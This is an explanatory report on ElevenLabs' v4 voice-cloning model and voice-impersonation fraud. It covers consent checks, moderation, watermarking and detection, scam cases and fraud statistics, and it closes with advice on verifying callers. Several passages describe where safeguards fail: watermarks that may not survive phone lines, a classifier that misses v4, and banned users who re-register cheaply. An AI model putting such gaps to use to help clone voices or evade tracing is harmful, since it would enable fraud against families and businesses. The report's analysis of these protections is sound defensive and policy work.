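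Verification is worth requiring even though impostors could switch to open-weight models, which run on a user's own computer, where no company can enforce it. Running such a model takes some skill and equipment, so verification would still protect people from impostors unwilling to make that effort. According to Claburn, Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that open-source software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to press companies to do better.

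Consumer Reports, as quoted in Hassan's letter, wanted companies to have both a technical consent check and better knowledge of their customers' identities "at a bare minimum". For instant clones, the consent check is more valuable because it can stop a clone before anyone hears it, while knowing a customer's name mostly helps after the harm. Google and OpenAI already require a consent check. It would be sensible for ElevenLabs to verify consent by default and have staff help speakers who cannot complete the check. If the check went smoothly, it would add perhaps a minute to the podcaster's repair.

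## Moderation, tracing and detection after a clone is made

Suppose a stranger has cloned the podcaster's voice by falsely confirming that she consented. ElevenLabs still has some control over how the clone is used. Limebear describes storage and synthesis as "handled entirely by the provider", so the stranger has to send ElevenLabs the text of every new sentence.

ElevenLabs can refuse to voice a text, check the audio, record which account requested it, delete the clone or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

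### Moderation and bans

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes two kinds of automated moderation. One can block some content, including scams, before the model generates it, and the other may classify finished audio to help human reviewers and investigators. ElevenLabs says on its safety page that it also gets information about misuse from outside organisations and takes reports from the public.

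Screening text for fraud is difficult because the words often look innocent. "Dad, I've crashed the car and I need money today" could come from a scammer, a radio dramatist or a person with ALS describing a real accident. A reviewer would probably learn more from the account's activity, such as whether it had made thirty clones that week and given them all the same line. According to the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked the company in her April letter whether it blocks phrases common in scams, how often it updates any list of them, and whether it detects users posing as bank or government officials.

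Eleven v4 Turbo generates speech in about a tenth of a second, so on a live call, any check that must finish before the audio plays has to be very quick. A slower check may not finish until after the call. ElevenLabs does not publish which checks it runs on Turbo.

Limebear says that enterprise customers can use Zero Retention Mode, which stops ElevenLabs from keeping the data in their requests. A hospital would have good reason to want this, but it could make a later investigation harder by leaving less to review. Limebear does not explain what account records remain.

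ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) lists four penalties: removing voices, putting users on probation, banning them and reporting them to the authorities. An unnamed source in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) said the company had already suspended the user behind the fake Biden call after tracing the audio.

In August 2025, ElevenLabs wrote that it permanently bans users who violate its policies. It now reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators". The policy may have softened, or the new wording may only describe the earlier practice more accurately. Users in the EU have six months to appeal, according to ConductAtlas' *ElevenLabs Safety Policy*, a machine-written summary of the company's terms.

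A ban's effectiveness depends on whether the company can keep the person out, and a new account that can clone voices costs as little as $1 for the first month. Hassan asked how ElevenLabs stops banned users from returning. Software from its payment company, Stripe, may be part of the answer. In May 2026, Stripe reported that the software had helped ElevenLabs block 2,000 users a day from abusing the free plan over the previous two months. The software compares devices, internet addresses and email domains to detect when one person has several accounts. The same signals could reveal a banned impersonator who signs up again, although Stripe does not mention that use.

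### What outsiders can check

Stripe's figure is the closest thing to a public count of ElevenLabs' enforcement, but it concerns people avoiding payment. ElevenLabs does not appear to publish how many users it bans for impersonation, how many reports it receives or how long it takes to act on them.

Hassan asked for several of these numbers, including how many attempts at unauthorised cloning ElevenLabs detected before the clone was made and how many only afterwards. She also sent letters to LOVO, Speechify and VEED, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). No reply from ElevenLabs seems to be public.

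ElevenLabs also gave no figures in response to an earlier request. In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the company what it had done to meet an industry agreement on election deepfakes. Emails released by the Brennan Center (2025) show that ElevenLabs replied within hours with a few lines referring the institute to the company's existing public updates.

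Other AI companies do publish some numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total is hard to interpret because it could reflect heavy abuse, good detection or a filter that bans too many accounts. More useful figures for ElevenLabs would be the share of abusive clones it found before a victim complained and how long the others stayed usable, since deleting a clone the next morning can't stop a call made ten minutes after the upload.

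ElevenLabs very probably wrote the case study about itself on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All the case study's links lead to ElevenLabs' own sites, and the contact address belongs to the company's safety team. NIST's *Use Cases* invites organisations to submit accounts of how they use its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and states that NIST does not validate or endorse them. The case study is therefore almost certainly not an independent assessment, and it deserves the same weight as the company's safety page.

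An independent test would be fairly simple if ElevenLabs agreed to it. Researchers could clone the voices of volunteers, submit both scam scripts and harmless drama, and count how many of each the company blocked. They could then report some of the finished clips through the public form and time the response.

### Account records and signed metadata

There are four main ways to find out where a suspicious clip came from. They differ in who can use them and how well they work on a damaged copy.

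| Method | Who can use it | What a positive result shows | After compression | After a phone call or re-recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | ElevenLabs, and police with its help | Which account requested the audio | Probably still works if the words are clear | Probably still works if the words are clear |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Anyone with the signed file and suitable software | Who signed the file, and that it has not changed since | Often lost | Lost |
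| Watermark (SynthID) | Anyone signed in to ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs generated the marked audio | Survives common types, according to ElevenLabs | Unconfirmed |
| AI Speech Classifier | Anyone | The audio resembles speech from older ElevenLabs models | Less accurate | Probably less accurate |

ElevenLabs says it can trace audio to the account that generated it, but doesn't say how. If it keeps the text of each request, it could search that text for the words in a clip. A sentence of fifteen or twenty words is usually distinctive enough to find, and a bad phone line wouldn't matter as long as someone could make out the words. The table's entries for account records are based on the assumption that ElevenLabs can do this kind of search.

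A match identifies an account, which may not lead to the person who used it. If the impersonator paid with a stolen card, the billing details belong to another victim. If he used a podcast-editing company's software, the account belongs to that company, and investigators need its records too.

Signed metadata is information attached to an audio file that describes its origin. ElevenLabs uses the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), according to Biometric Update. The method works roughly like this:

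1. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the file. Even a tiny change to the audio would give a different hash.
2. ElevenLabs signs the hash and the description of the file's origin with a secret key.
3. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, then recalculate the hash to check that the audio has not changed.

A valid signature is very strong evidence about that particular file, but it is easy to lose. Many websites and audio programs discard metadata when they convert a file, a phone call transmits only the sound, and recording a loudspeaker creates a new file without the signature.

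Signed metadata is therefore most useful to people who want to be open about where their audio came from. The podcaster could publish the corrected episode with a record that one sentence is synthetic, if her editing software preserves it. Someone trying to deceive her sister would have no reason to keep the metadata. Missing metadata is not suspicious, since most ordinary recordings never had any.

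### The SynthID watermark

A watermark is part of the sound itself, so it remains when a file loses its metadata. ElevenLabs uses SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind that hides an inaudible pattern in the audio. The pattern sits at frequencies where louder sounds mask it, just as talking can make a ticking clock hard to hear.

In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher explained that the company was starting with speech generated by free users. Free users cannot clone voices, so the watermark came to most cloned voices later than the first announcement might suggest. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company planned to extend watermarking from free users and "select paid features" to all plans during July 2026, and no audio from before June carries the mark. Limebear has since written that the API embeds SynthID "into every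 generation". Audio from other companies' models that ElevenLabs resells is generally an exception.

Fletcher says each audio file gets its own pattern. If ElevenLabs stores that pattern with the account details, the company could use it like a serial number to find the request that produced the file. Fletcher does not say whether the company does this. Hassan asked whether the police get more information from the mark than the public does, and that question is also open.

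A member of the public can check a clip for a watermark by signing in to a free ElevenLabs account and uploading the clip to the Audio Detector. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* states that no other platform can read the company's marks. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*, from August 2026, states that Google's tools cannot read them either, though the technology is Google's. Someone with an unexplained voicemail therefore has to guess which company's model produced it, then look for that company's detector.

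A positive result shows that ElevenLabs generated the marked audio, but not whose voice it is, whether that person agreed or whether anyone meant to deceive. The podcaster's honest correction should carry the same kind of mark as a stranger's fake. A negative result proves less, because the clip could be real, come from another model or have lost its mark.

Fletcher also says that nobody can copy the watermark onto audio ElevenLabs did not generate. If people could forge the watermark, a politician caught on tape could add it to the genuine recording and dismiss the recording as AI-generated.

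According to Fletcher, the watermark survives compression, trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. He reports a "high detection rate" and few false positives but gives no numbers, and he does not mention phone lines or re-recording. A traditional phone line would cut off any part of the pattern above about 3,400 hertz, and re-recording adds echo and background noise. It is unconfirmed whether enough of the pattern survives, which is the most important thing to know about the watermark for impersonation by phone. Google DeepMind (2024) cautioned that SynthID "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries", though it can make misuse harder.

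### Whether the public detector covers v4

If the Audio Detector finds no watermark, it uses the AI Speech Classifier, which has been public since 2023. The classifier checks for statistical traces of synthetic speech, so it does not need a watermark. It also has its own page, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier*, where anyone can upload audio without signing in. The page returns the probability that the audio came from ElevenLabs and the closest matching voices in the company's library. It examines only the first minute, so it would miss the podcaster's corrected sentence if that came forty minutes into the episode.

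ElevenLabs' classifier probably does not work on v4. In August 2026, ElevenLabs described it as a legacy tool that recognises only speech from older models. A 2025 version of ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* already warned that the tool did not reliably classify v3 audio. The warning was gone by November 2026, but nothing had been added to suggest that the tool can recognise v4.

The Audio Detector should still cover v4 through the watermark, because v4 is ElevenLabs' own model and came out two months after the company planned to finish adding watermarks. ElevenLabs does not confirm this specifically for v4 in its detector guides. A user could check for about half a cent by generating a sentence with v4 and uploading it. To test whether detection still works after a phone call, the user could play the sentence down a phone line, record it at the other end and upload the recording.

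Detecting a v4 clip depends almost entirely on the watermark. If a phone call has destroyed the watermark, the classifier is unlikely to identify the clip without it, and a negative result from the detector would be almost no evidence that the clip wasn't made with v4.

Even on unmodified audio of the speech it was built to detect, the classifier misses one in five clips, by ElevenLabs' own figures. The company reports 80% recall (the share of ElevenLabs clips it catches) and 99% precision (the share of its positive results that are correct). At launch, the company claimed over 99% accuracy on unmodified audio and over 90% after a codec or added echo, with lower accuracy after further processing, according to Plushcap's *Introducing ElevenLabs AI Speech Classifier*.

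Experts were already sceptical of audio deepfake detectors in 2024. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, tried four of them, including ElevenLabs', on a recording of the Biden call. The computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian told its reporters, "You cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today". Both the detectors and the voices they need to detect have changed since then.

### Why most alarms may be false

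A detector with a high success rate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm if clones are rare. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 10,000 calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of real voices. It therefore flags 95 clones and 198 real voices, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
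|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real voices | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

About two out of three flagged callers are real people. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of real callers, but they outnumber clones 99 to 1. If half the calls used clones, the same detector would flag 4,750 clones and 100 real callers, and about 98% of its flags would be correct.

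ElevenLabs' 99% precision likewise depends on the mix of clips in its test, which the company does not give. If the test used equal numbers of ElevenLabs clips and other clips, 80% recall and 99% precision would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. Among the bank's 10,000 calls, a detector with those rates would flag 80 clones and about 80 real callers, so only about half its flags would be correct, even before accounting for any accuracy lost over the phone line.

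Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the bank does with a flag. Asking the 293 flagged callers for a second proof of identity would be reasonable, because it would stop most of the clones and delay 198 customers by only a minute each. Hanging up on them would be bad policy. Five of the other 9,707 callers were also clones, which is a reason not to treat unflagged callers as verified.

A second detector is likely to have trouble with the same bad lines and unusual voices as the first. If their mistakes were independent, the second would pass on about 90 clones and only 4 real callers, but their mistakes probably overlap, so it would help less than that. A check that doesn't depend on sound, such as phoning the customer back on a known number, is more likely to catch what the first detector missed.

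A detector may also correctly flag synthetic audio from an innocent caller, such as someone who has lost their speech to ALS and uses a voice clone to phone the bank. The bank needs to know whether the caller is its customer, which a detector of synthetic speech can't determine.

### Protection during a call

Most of these methods help only after a call is over. Suppose a scammer uses a clone of the podcaster's voice to phone her sister and ask for money. The sister sends it within minutes, and the two realise what happened when they talk that evening. The Audio Detector needs an uploaded file, and the sister probably didn't record the call. If ElevenLabs kept the text, it might still find the scammer's account by searching for the words she remembers. This could help the police and protect the next victim, but it would come too late to stop the payment.

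To protect the sister during the call, something, perhaps her phone or her phone company, would have to analyse the sound as it arrived. Real-time detectors exist, but mainly for organisations. In *Expanding Audio Detection with ElevenLabs*, Shahriyari announced that his company, Reality Defender, had partnered with ElevenLabs to improve its detection of synthetic speech. ElevenLabs says large enterprises and governments use Reality Defender's real-time tools. These may protect a bank's call centre, but they don't help a family on an ordinary phone line.

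A phone company could in principle check calls for the watermark, but ElevenLabs would have to let it read the watermark, which would also have to survive transmission over the phone line. ElevenLabs could itself cut off a clone in the middle of a live call, because each reply needs new audio. It would first have to work out that the call was a fraud, from text alone and within a minute or two.

There is limited evidence on how often people notice a synthetic voice unaided during a live conversation, because most listening tests use short recorded clips. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has partnered with ElevenLabs to study this and how a speaker's perceived identity affects trust.

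### The 2026 elections

ElevenLabs released v4 five weeks before the US midterm elections and just before Brazil's October elections. It had published its election measures in July and updated them on 5 October, a week after the release.

Most of the general safeguards, including the list of blocked voices, were already in place. ElevenLabs says it expands the list as new election cycles begin. The specific measures were mainly partnerships. In Brazil, the company signed an agreement with the Superior Electoral Court, its first with a national electoral authority, and joined the court's programme against misinformation. It also supplied speech technology for the court's information service so that citizens could ask questions aloud. In the United States, it worked with a Californian task force on fraud that uses technology.

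Senator Mark Warner (2026) had asked for more in a March letter to 17 companies, including ElevenLabs (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He wanted makers of generative AI to attach content credentials, share their detection methods with trusted organisations and require companies that resell their models to take similar steps. He also asked for rapid-response channels for journalists, a way for victims to report impersonation, and staff who would look for impersonation campaigns and warn the people targeted.

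ElevenLabs meets some of these requests with its signed metadata, its watermark and its public reporting form. Its election announcement does not mention a rapid-response channel or a system for warning victims. It also omits the number of candidates on the blocked list and the number of election fakes the company has removed, so readers cannot judge how well the measures worked.

ElevenLabs also promised to train the partners of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations that investigates manipulated content. The announcement names only one of the tools they would learn, the AI Speech Classifier, which the company says works only on older models. To check a suspected v4 clip, the journalists would need the Audio Detector and a copy of the clip with its watermark intact.

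## Impersonation and fraud

Impersonation means making people believe that a particular person is speaking when someone else is. Fraud means deceiving someone to get money or something else of value. A caller who uses a clone of the podcaster's voice to ask her sister for money is doing both, but either can happen without the other.

If a stranger posts a clip of the podcaster's cloned voice insulting one of her guests, he has impersonated her without defrauding anybody, because nobody has paid him anything. She may still lose the guest and some listeners.

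Romance scammers often pose as someone who does not exist, so a ready-made synthetic voice is enough. Senator Hassan noted in her April letter, available on the Joint Economic Committee's website, that ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices". A scammer who used one would not need to clone anyone, so the consent checks on cloning would not apply.

### Four common forms

In a family-emergency scam, the victim gets a call in which a relative seems to be in trouble and the caller demands money. In May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, and said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising before the man took over. According to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired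 $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work the whole time.

Suspected voice-cloning scam calls predate ElevenLabs. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) describes the earliest suspected case known to Ferraro, from February 2020. A Pennsylvania lawyer heard what he took for his son's voice and nearly sent $9,000 in bail money, stopping only when his son phoned him.

Some fraudsters impersonate executives to deceive a company's employees. In 2019, a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 to a foreign account after a caller who sounded like his boss ordered him to, according to Hassan's letter. In the best-known recent case, fraudsters invited an employee of the engineering firm Arup to a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Ferraro says the employee sent $25.6 million in fifteen transactions. The employee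 could also see familiar faces on the call, so the voices were only part of the deception.

People usually make political fakes to influence votes or damage reputations, so these fakes may not be fraud in the sense used here. They need a famous voice, and famous people have hours of speech online, so a ten-second minimum makes little difference to someone impersonating a president. It may matter to someone impersonating a school board candidate.

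To pass a bank's voice check, a clone has to fool software instead of a person. Hassan's letter cites reports by Vice in 2023 and the BBC in 2024 that cloned voices had passed such checks. How much a thief gains by passing depends on what else the bank requires, such as a code from the customer's phone.

Scammers also pose as tax officials or bank staff, but few victims know what the real official sounds like, so any confident voice will do. Cloning matters most when the victim would recognize the real voice or a bank's software uses it to verify the customer.

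### The argument from sample length

The case against cloning from short samples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many more people have ten clean seconds of speech online than have several minutes.
2. Clones made from such short samples can deceive.
3. The provider's checks will not stop enough misuse.
4. Therefore, wider access to short-sample cloning raises harm.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people who misuse the service could not do the same damage without it. That assumption is doubtful because they could use open-weight models instead.

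### How many more people ten seconds exposes

Cutting the required sample to ten seconds almost certainly exposes more people to voice cloning. Plenty of people have never given an interview or recorded a podcast but have said a few sentences in a friend's birthday video. The people newly exposed are those with at least ten seconds of audio online but less than older systems needed. There seems to be no count of them. The total number of people with ten seconds online would be too high, because it includes people with several clean minutes online, who were already easy to clone.

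This group may be smaller than it sounds. Arshad reports that scammers take voice samples from Instagram and TikTok videos, and a person with one usable video there often has several more.

Most of these people may have been exposed before v4, since the ten-second figure was already circulating. If the minimum did not change in September, v4 added nobody to the group and should not be blamed for the short minimum. The risk is the same either way, because a person whose only public recording is a twelve-second toast is equally exposed whichever model lowered the limit.

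Arshad also repeats a claim by the security company McAfee that three seconds of audio gave an "85% match" to the speaker. McAfee sells protection against scams, and a percentage match means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

### Likeness and urgency

Listening studies are evidence that cloned voices can deceive people. The evidence is weaker for clones made from ten seconds of audio, and no published test shows how often a v4 clone would fool a relative of the speaker.

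A scammer's fake voice may not need to sound much like the real person. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, written for the American Bankers Association, Benda (2026) says that a fake "only needs to be credible enough", particularly when the scammer adds urgency, secrecy and stolen personal details. Del Mastro heard the voice briefly, and then a man shouted instructions at her for hours. Crying also disguises a voice, so a frightened parent may accept a stranger's sobs as her child's. If victims comply mainly out of fear, neither a ten-second clone nor a better one makes the scam much more effective.

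Benda says, however, that voice cloning can remove one of the main reasons a victim might question the call. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. A ten-second recording captures timbre better than it captures other features of a voice, so it may supply the part of the likeness that matters most to a scammer.

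Urgency and a familiar voice probably reinforce each other. Fear makes the victim less able to notice flaws in the clone, and the familiar voice makes the frightening story believable. To measure how much the clone adds, researchers would have to compare the same call with and without it. Testing unsuspecting families would be unethical, but volunteers could agree to receive a test call at an unannounced time in the next few months.

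### Checks and tracing

ElevenLabs describes its protections as overlapping, so that "if one layer is evaded, others remain". This argument is reasonable for a famous voice, but an ordinary person's voice has fewer layers of protection, mainly text moderation and account monitoring.

ElevenLabs can also trace misuse to an account, which may deter criminals who know this. The deterrent effect depends on how often people request a trace, and few victims of a family-emergency scam call know which company to contact. A scammer abroad has less to fear even if the trace succeeds.

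ElevenLabs does not publish the figures needed to settle whether its checks stop enough misuse. The argument that the checks fall short is strongest for private individuals, who are also the people exposed by a short minimum recording length.

### Open-weight models

A criminal who cannot use ElevenLabs can download another model. Confucius4-TTS and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-TTS can both clone a voice from three seconds of audio, with no provider to check consent or trace the output. Hassan's letter quotes the security company NCC Group, which found in 2025 that the tools for live voice cloning were accessible to people "with even limited technical and financial means".

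The harm a service adds is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 calls with clones from one service, and 2% succeed. Without the service, 600 of those calls would have used another cloning tool with the same success rate, 300 would have used an ordinary voice with half the success rate, and 100 would never have happened. Fifteen calls would then have succeeded instead of 20, so the service adds five successful calls.

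| | Calls | Success rate | Successful scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the service | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Without it: another cloning tool | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Without it: an ordinary voice | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Without it: no call | 100 | – | 0 |

In this hypothetical example, callers used the service in 20 scams, but 15 would have happened without it, so it added only five. If every caller could switch to an equally good tool with no extra expense or effort, the service would add none.

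Switching does take skill and hardware, though. Cheap, easy tools can also make more calls worthwhile. If an attempt costs $10 in time and money and a success brings in $5,000, the scammer breaks even with one success in 500. At $1 an attempt, one in 5,000 is enough, so it pays to call many people who would probably hang up. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by 90% or more over the next few years.

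Quality and speed also differ between tools. NCC Group called live conversation "a key requirement" for voice-based phishing, because a recording cannot answer questions. Staniszewski and Dabkowski promise conversational speed from v4 Turbo, along with convincing emotion and fluency in many languages. These features would help fraudsters for the same reasons they help a customer service line that deals with upset callers in several countries.

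The argument against short-sample cloning therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. An easy-to-use service that accepts ten seconds of audio probably adds some harm, mainly to people with few recordings of their voice online. Any harm v4 itself has added probably comes more from its speed, acting and languages than from the ten-second minimum.

### The celebrity clips of 2023

The first widely reported misuse of ElevenLabs' software involved impersonation but no attempt to get money. In January 2023, users of the message board 4chan shared synthetic clips of celebrities. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a member of Congress, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023).

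Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found the posts and linked them to ElevenLabs. The company acknowledged a growing number of "voice cloning misuse cases" and said it could trace any clip to the user who generated it. It did not say publicly whether it had identified the people behind these clips.

ElevenLabs responded by announcing that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, release a detection tool, and ban accounts reported for harmful content. It also considered requiring full identification and checking every cloning request by hand. Nearly four years later, free users still cannot clone voices, but most people can make an instant clone without full identification or a manual check.

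### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes how Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, identified the software. Pindrop removed the noise and silence from a recording of the call, cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. It concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs.

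When Bloomberg journalists uploaded a recording of the call, obtained from the state attorney general's office, ElevenLabs' own classifier gave only a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or made with ElevenLabs. The result rose to 84% when they uploaded Pindrop's cleaned version. Pindrop's founder said the only files available for immediate analysis were recordings of the phone call, which had lost some of the information that makes synthetic speech easier to identify.

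The person whose account ElevenLabs suspended may not have planned the call. Hassan's letter cites an NBC News report in which a New Orleans magician said a Democratic operative had paid him to make the recording.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against him, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

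Investigators had unusual advantages in this case. The call was public, the victim was the president, people had recorded it, and a specialist company analysed it within days. Even so, the primary was over before news of the suspension came out. A family that loses $5,000 in a private call can expect much less help.

No case of impersonation or fraud involving Eleven v4 seems to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that v4 is safe, because the model is only ten weeks old and victims rarely find out which software a caller used.

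### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, these complaints "contained references to" AI, so the total includes written messages, fake photographs and false investment schemes as well as cloned voices.

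The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, collects its own reports of fraud. The table compares the main figures for 2025.

| Source and category | Reports | Reported losses | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints | 1,008,597 | Nearly $21 billion | All internet crime reported to the FBI |
| FBI, people over 60 | – | $7.7 billion | The same crimes, with or without AI |
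| FBI, AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | Complaints that mention any kind of AI |
| FTC, all fraud | 3 million | $15.9 billion | Fraud of every kind |
| FTC, imposter scams | Over 1 million | $3.5 billion | False officials, businesses, relatives and others |

Americans over 60 lost $7.7 billion across all complaints counted by the FBI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Speakers often cite this figure in discussions of AI, so it is easy to mistake for AI-related losses. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts older adults' AI-related losses at $352 million, less than a twentieth of that amount. An unknown part of the $352 million is due to voice cloning.

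AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints to the FBI and 4% of the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, which leaves $261 million for everything else, including family-emergency calls and executive impersonation. Losses from voice cloning could exceed $261 million, because some investment scams also use cloned voices, often of celebrities.

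The FTC's imposter figure is an even poorer guide to voice cloning. FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impostors to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. Adding the FTC's figures to the FBI's would also double-count victims who report to both.

All these totals depend on victims reporting their losses. Winters estimates that the true cost of online scams is 7 to 25 times the reported $21 billion, but he also puts it at "up to" $148.2 billion, which is only about seven times the reported figure. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how many victims don't report.

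Surveys reach people who never file a report, but they rely on what victims know. Arshad describes a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that estimated 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. As far as the victims knew, about 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake.

A late-2024 survey by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, gives an implausibly high figure for voice-cloning fraud. According to Ferraro, Hiya estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call with a cloned voice in the past year, and that 35% of those had lost money. That would mean about 9% of the population lost money to cloned voices in one year, while Gallup's estimate for all scams in the United States is about 6% of adults. Many of Hiya's respondents probably had no way of knowing whether the voice was a clone.

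Forecasts are even less certain. Hassan and Ferraro both cite a prediction by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could enable $40 billion in annual US fraud losses by 2027. That is about 45 times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025, and the forecast covers much more than voice fraud.

### Why victims seldom know which tool a caller used

Del Mastro told senators, "It was absolutely her voice." Her certainty is good evidence that the voice convinced her, but not of how the caller produced it. He might have used a clone, a recording of a stranger crying, or an accomplice on the line. Poor sound and fear make these hard to tell apart, and she had no reason to analyse the voice until the call was over.

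Even if the voice was a clone, identifying the software that made it would require a recording, and most people do not record their calls. Investigators would then have to compare the recording with the output of many systems, as Pindrop did. Tracing the money is usually more useful to police because it can lead to a suspect, even if it doesn't identify the software.

A conviction may not establish whether a scam used AI. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who was sentenced to prison for his part in taking around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The local newspaper attributed the claim of AI involvement to the victims, one of whom described hearing "my son's voice full of terror". The letter does not mention police finding any software.

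Statistics on AI fraud can be too low or too high. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, since a victim who believed the voice was real would not mention AI. But a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for a call made by a human actor. More publicity about cloning could therefore raise the number of reports even if scammers' methods stayed the same.

### The July 2026 Senate hearing

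On 29 July 2026, two months before v4's release, the Senate Special Committee on Aging heard evidence about AI and fraud against older people. The committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) lists five witnesses: Del Mastro, Benda, Ferraro, Winters and David Amron, a Los Angeles surgeon. Amron said that fraudsters had made a fake video of him endorsing a medical product, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026).

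The witnesses largely agreed about the danger but differed over who should act. Benda, speaking for the banks, wanted technology and phone companies to take more responsibility for stopping criminals before they reach a victim. Banks have an interest in that answer because they are under pressure to refund stolen money, but he had evidence that the problem often starts outside the banks. In a survey of 14 large banks, two said that 40% of the calls that appeared to come from their numbers were fake.

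Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, blamed weak regulation and described a "scam stack" of companies, including data brokers, advertising platforms and payment services. He said voice-cloning companies were among those that needed better safeguards. Ferraro put more weight on public education, coordination between agencies and better detection tools.

Senators from both parties promoted bills for a national strategy against scams, a central portal for reporting them, and better training for police. The portal would reduce double counting. It could also collect the same details about the call from every victim, such as whether they recognised the voice and have a recording, which would make the figures on cloning much more useful.

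Hassan has continued a separate investigation into scams. Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee had released a report on scams by early November, according to Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the report includes ElevenLabs' answers to Hassan's April letter.

### Checking who is calling

The best defence against a suspicious call is to hang up and phone the person on a number you already have. This works however good the clone is, because the caller controls only the call he made. The number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, since scammers can fake it. When Del Mastro finally phoned her daughter, she learned that her daughter was safe.

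The caller will usually try to stop the victim from contacting the relative. He may say that the relative has lost her phone, or that the victim must not talk to anyone. An order to keep the call secret is a strong warning sign. If the relative does not answer, a spouse, friend or employer may know where she is.

Hyun and Ferraro both recommend that families agree on a secret word or phrase. It is most useful when a relative really could be calling from an unfamiliar phone. It should not be something a stranger could find online, such as a pet's name. People under stress can forget a code word, so a wrong answer is a reason to check further, not proof of a scam.

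Ferraro also advises people to listen for odd intonation or word choice. This may expose a poor clone, but it is a weak defence against a good one, so nobody should trust a voice just because it sounds right. He also recommends posting less online and making social media profiles private. This can limit the recordings available to strangers, but keeping every ten-second clip of one's voice off the internet is very hard, especially when friends post videos too.

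Companies can apply the same principle by requiring a second person to approve large payments, and by phoning the executive on a number from the staff directory. The second check has to be independent of the first. Arup's employee initially suspected phishing, but seeing familiar colleagues on the video call reassured him. The fraudsters had faked all of them, so seeing several colleagues was no more reliable than seeing one.

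Customers who get a call that seems to come from their bank can call the number printed on their card. Benda repeats the Federal Communications Commission's rule that a bank will never call or text to ask customers to move money to protect it.

Someone who gets a call asking for money in a relative's voice can say they will call straight back, then dial the relative's usual number. Anyone who has already paid should call their bank immediately, then report the crime to the police and the FBI. They should also keep any voicemail, which may be the only audio an investigator can test.

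## Legal duties of users and of ElevenLabs

Suppose a customer clones a colleague's voice from a ten-second voicemail she left him. He uses the clone to announce in the office group chat that she is leaving to join a circus. A week later, he uses it to leave the accounts department a message asking them to send $4,800 to a new bank account.

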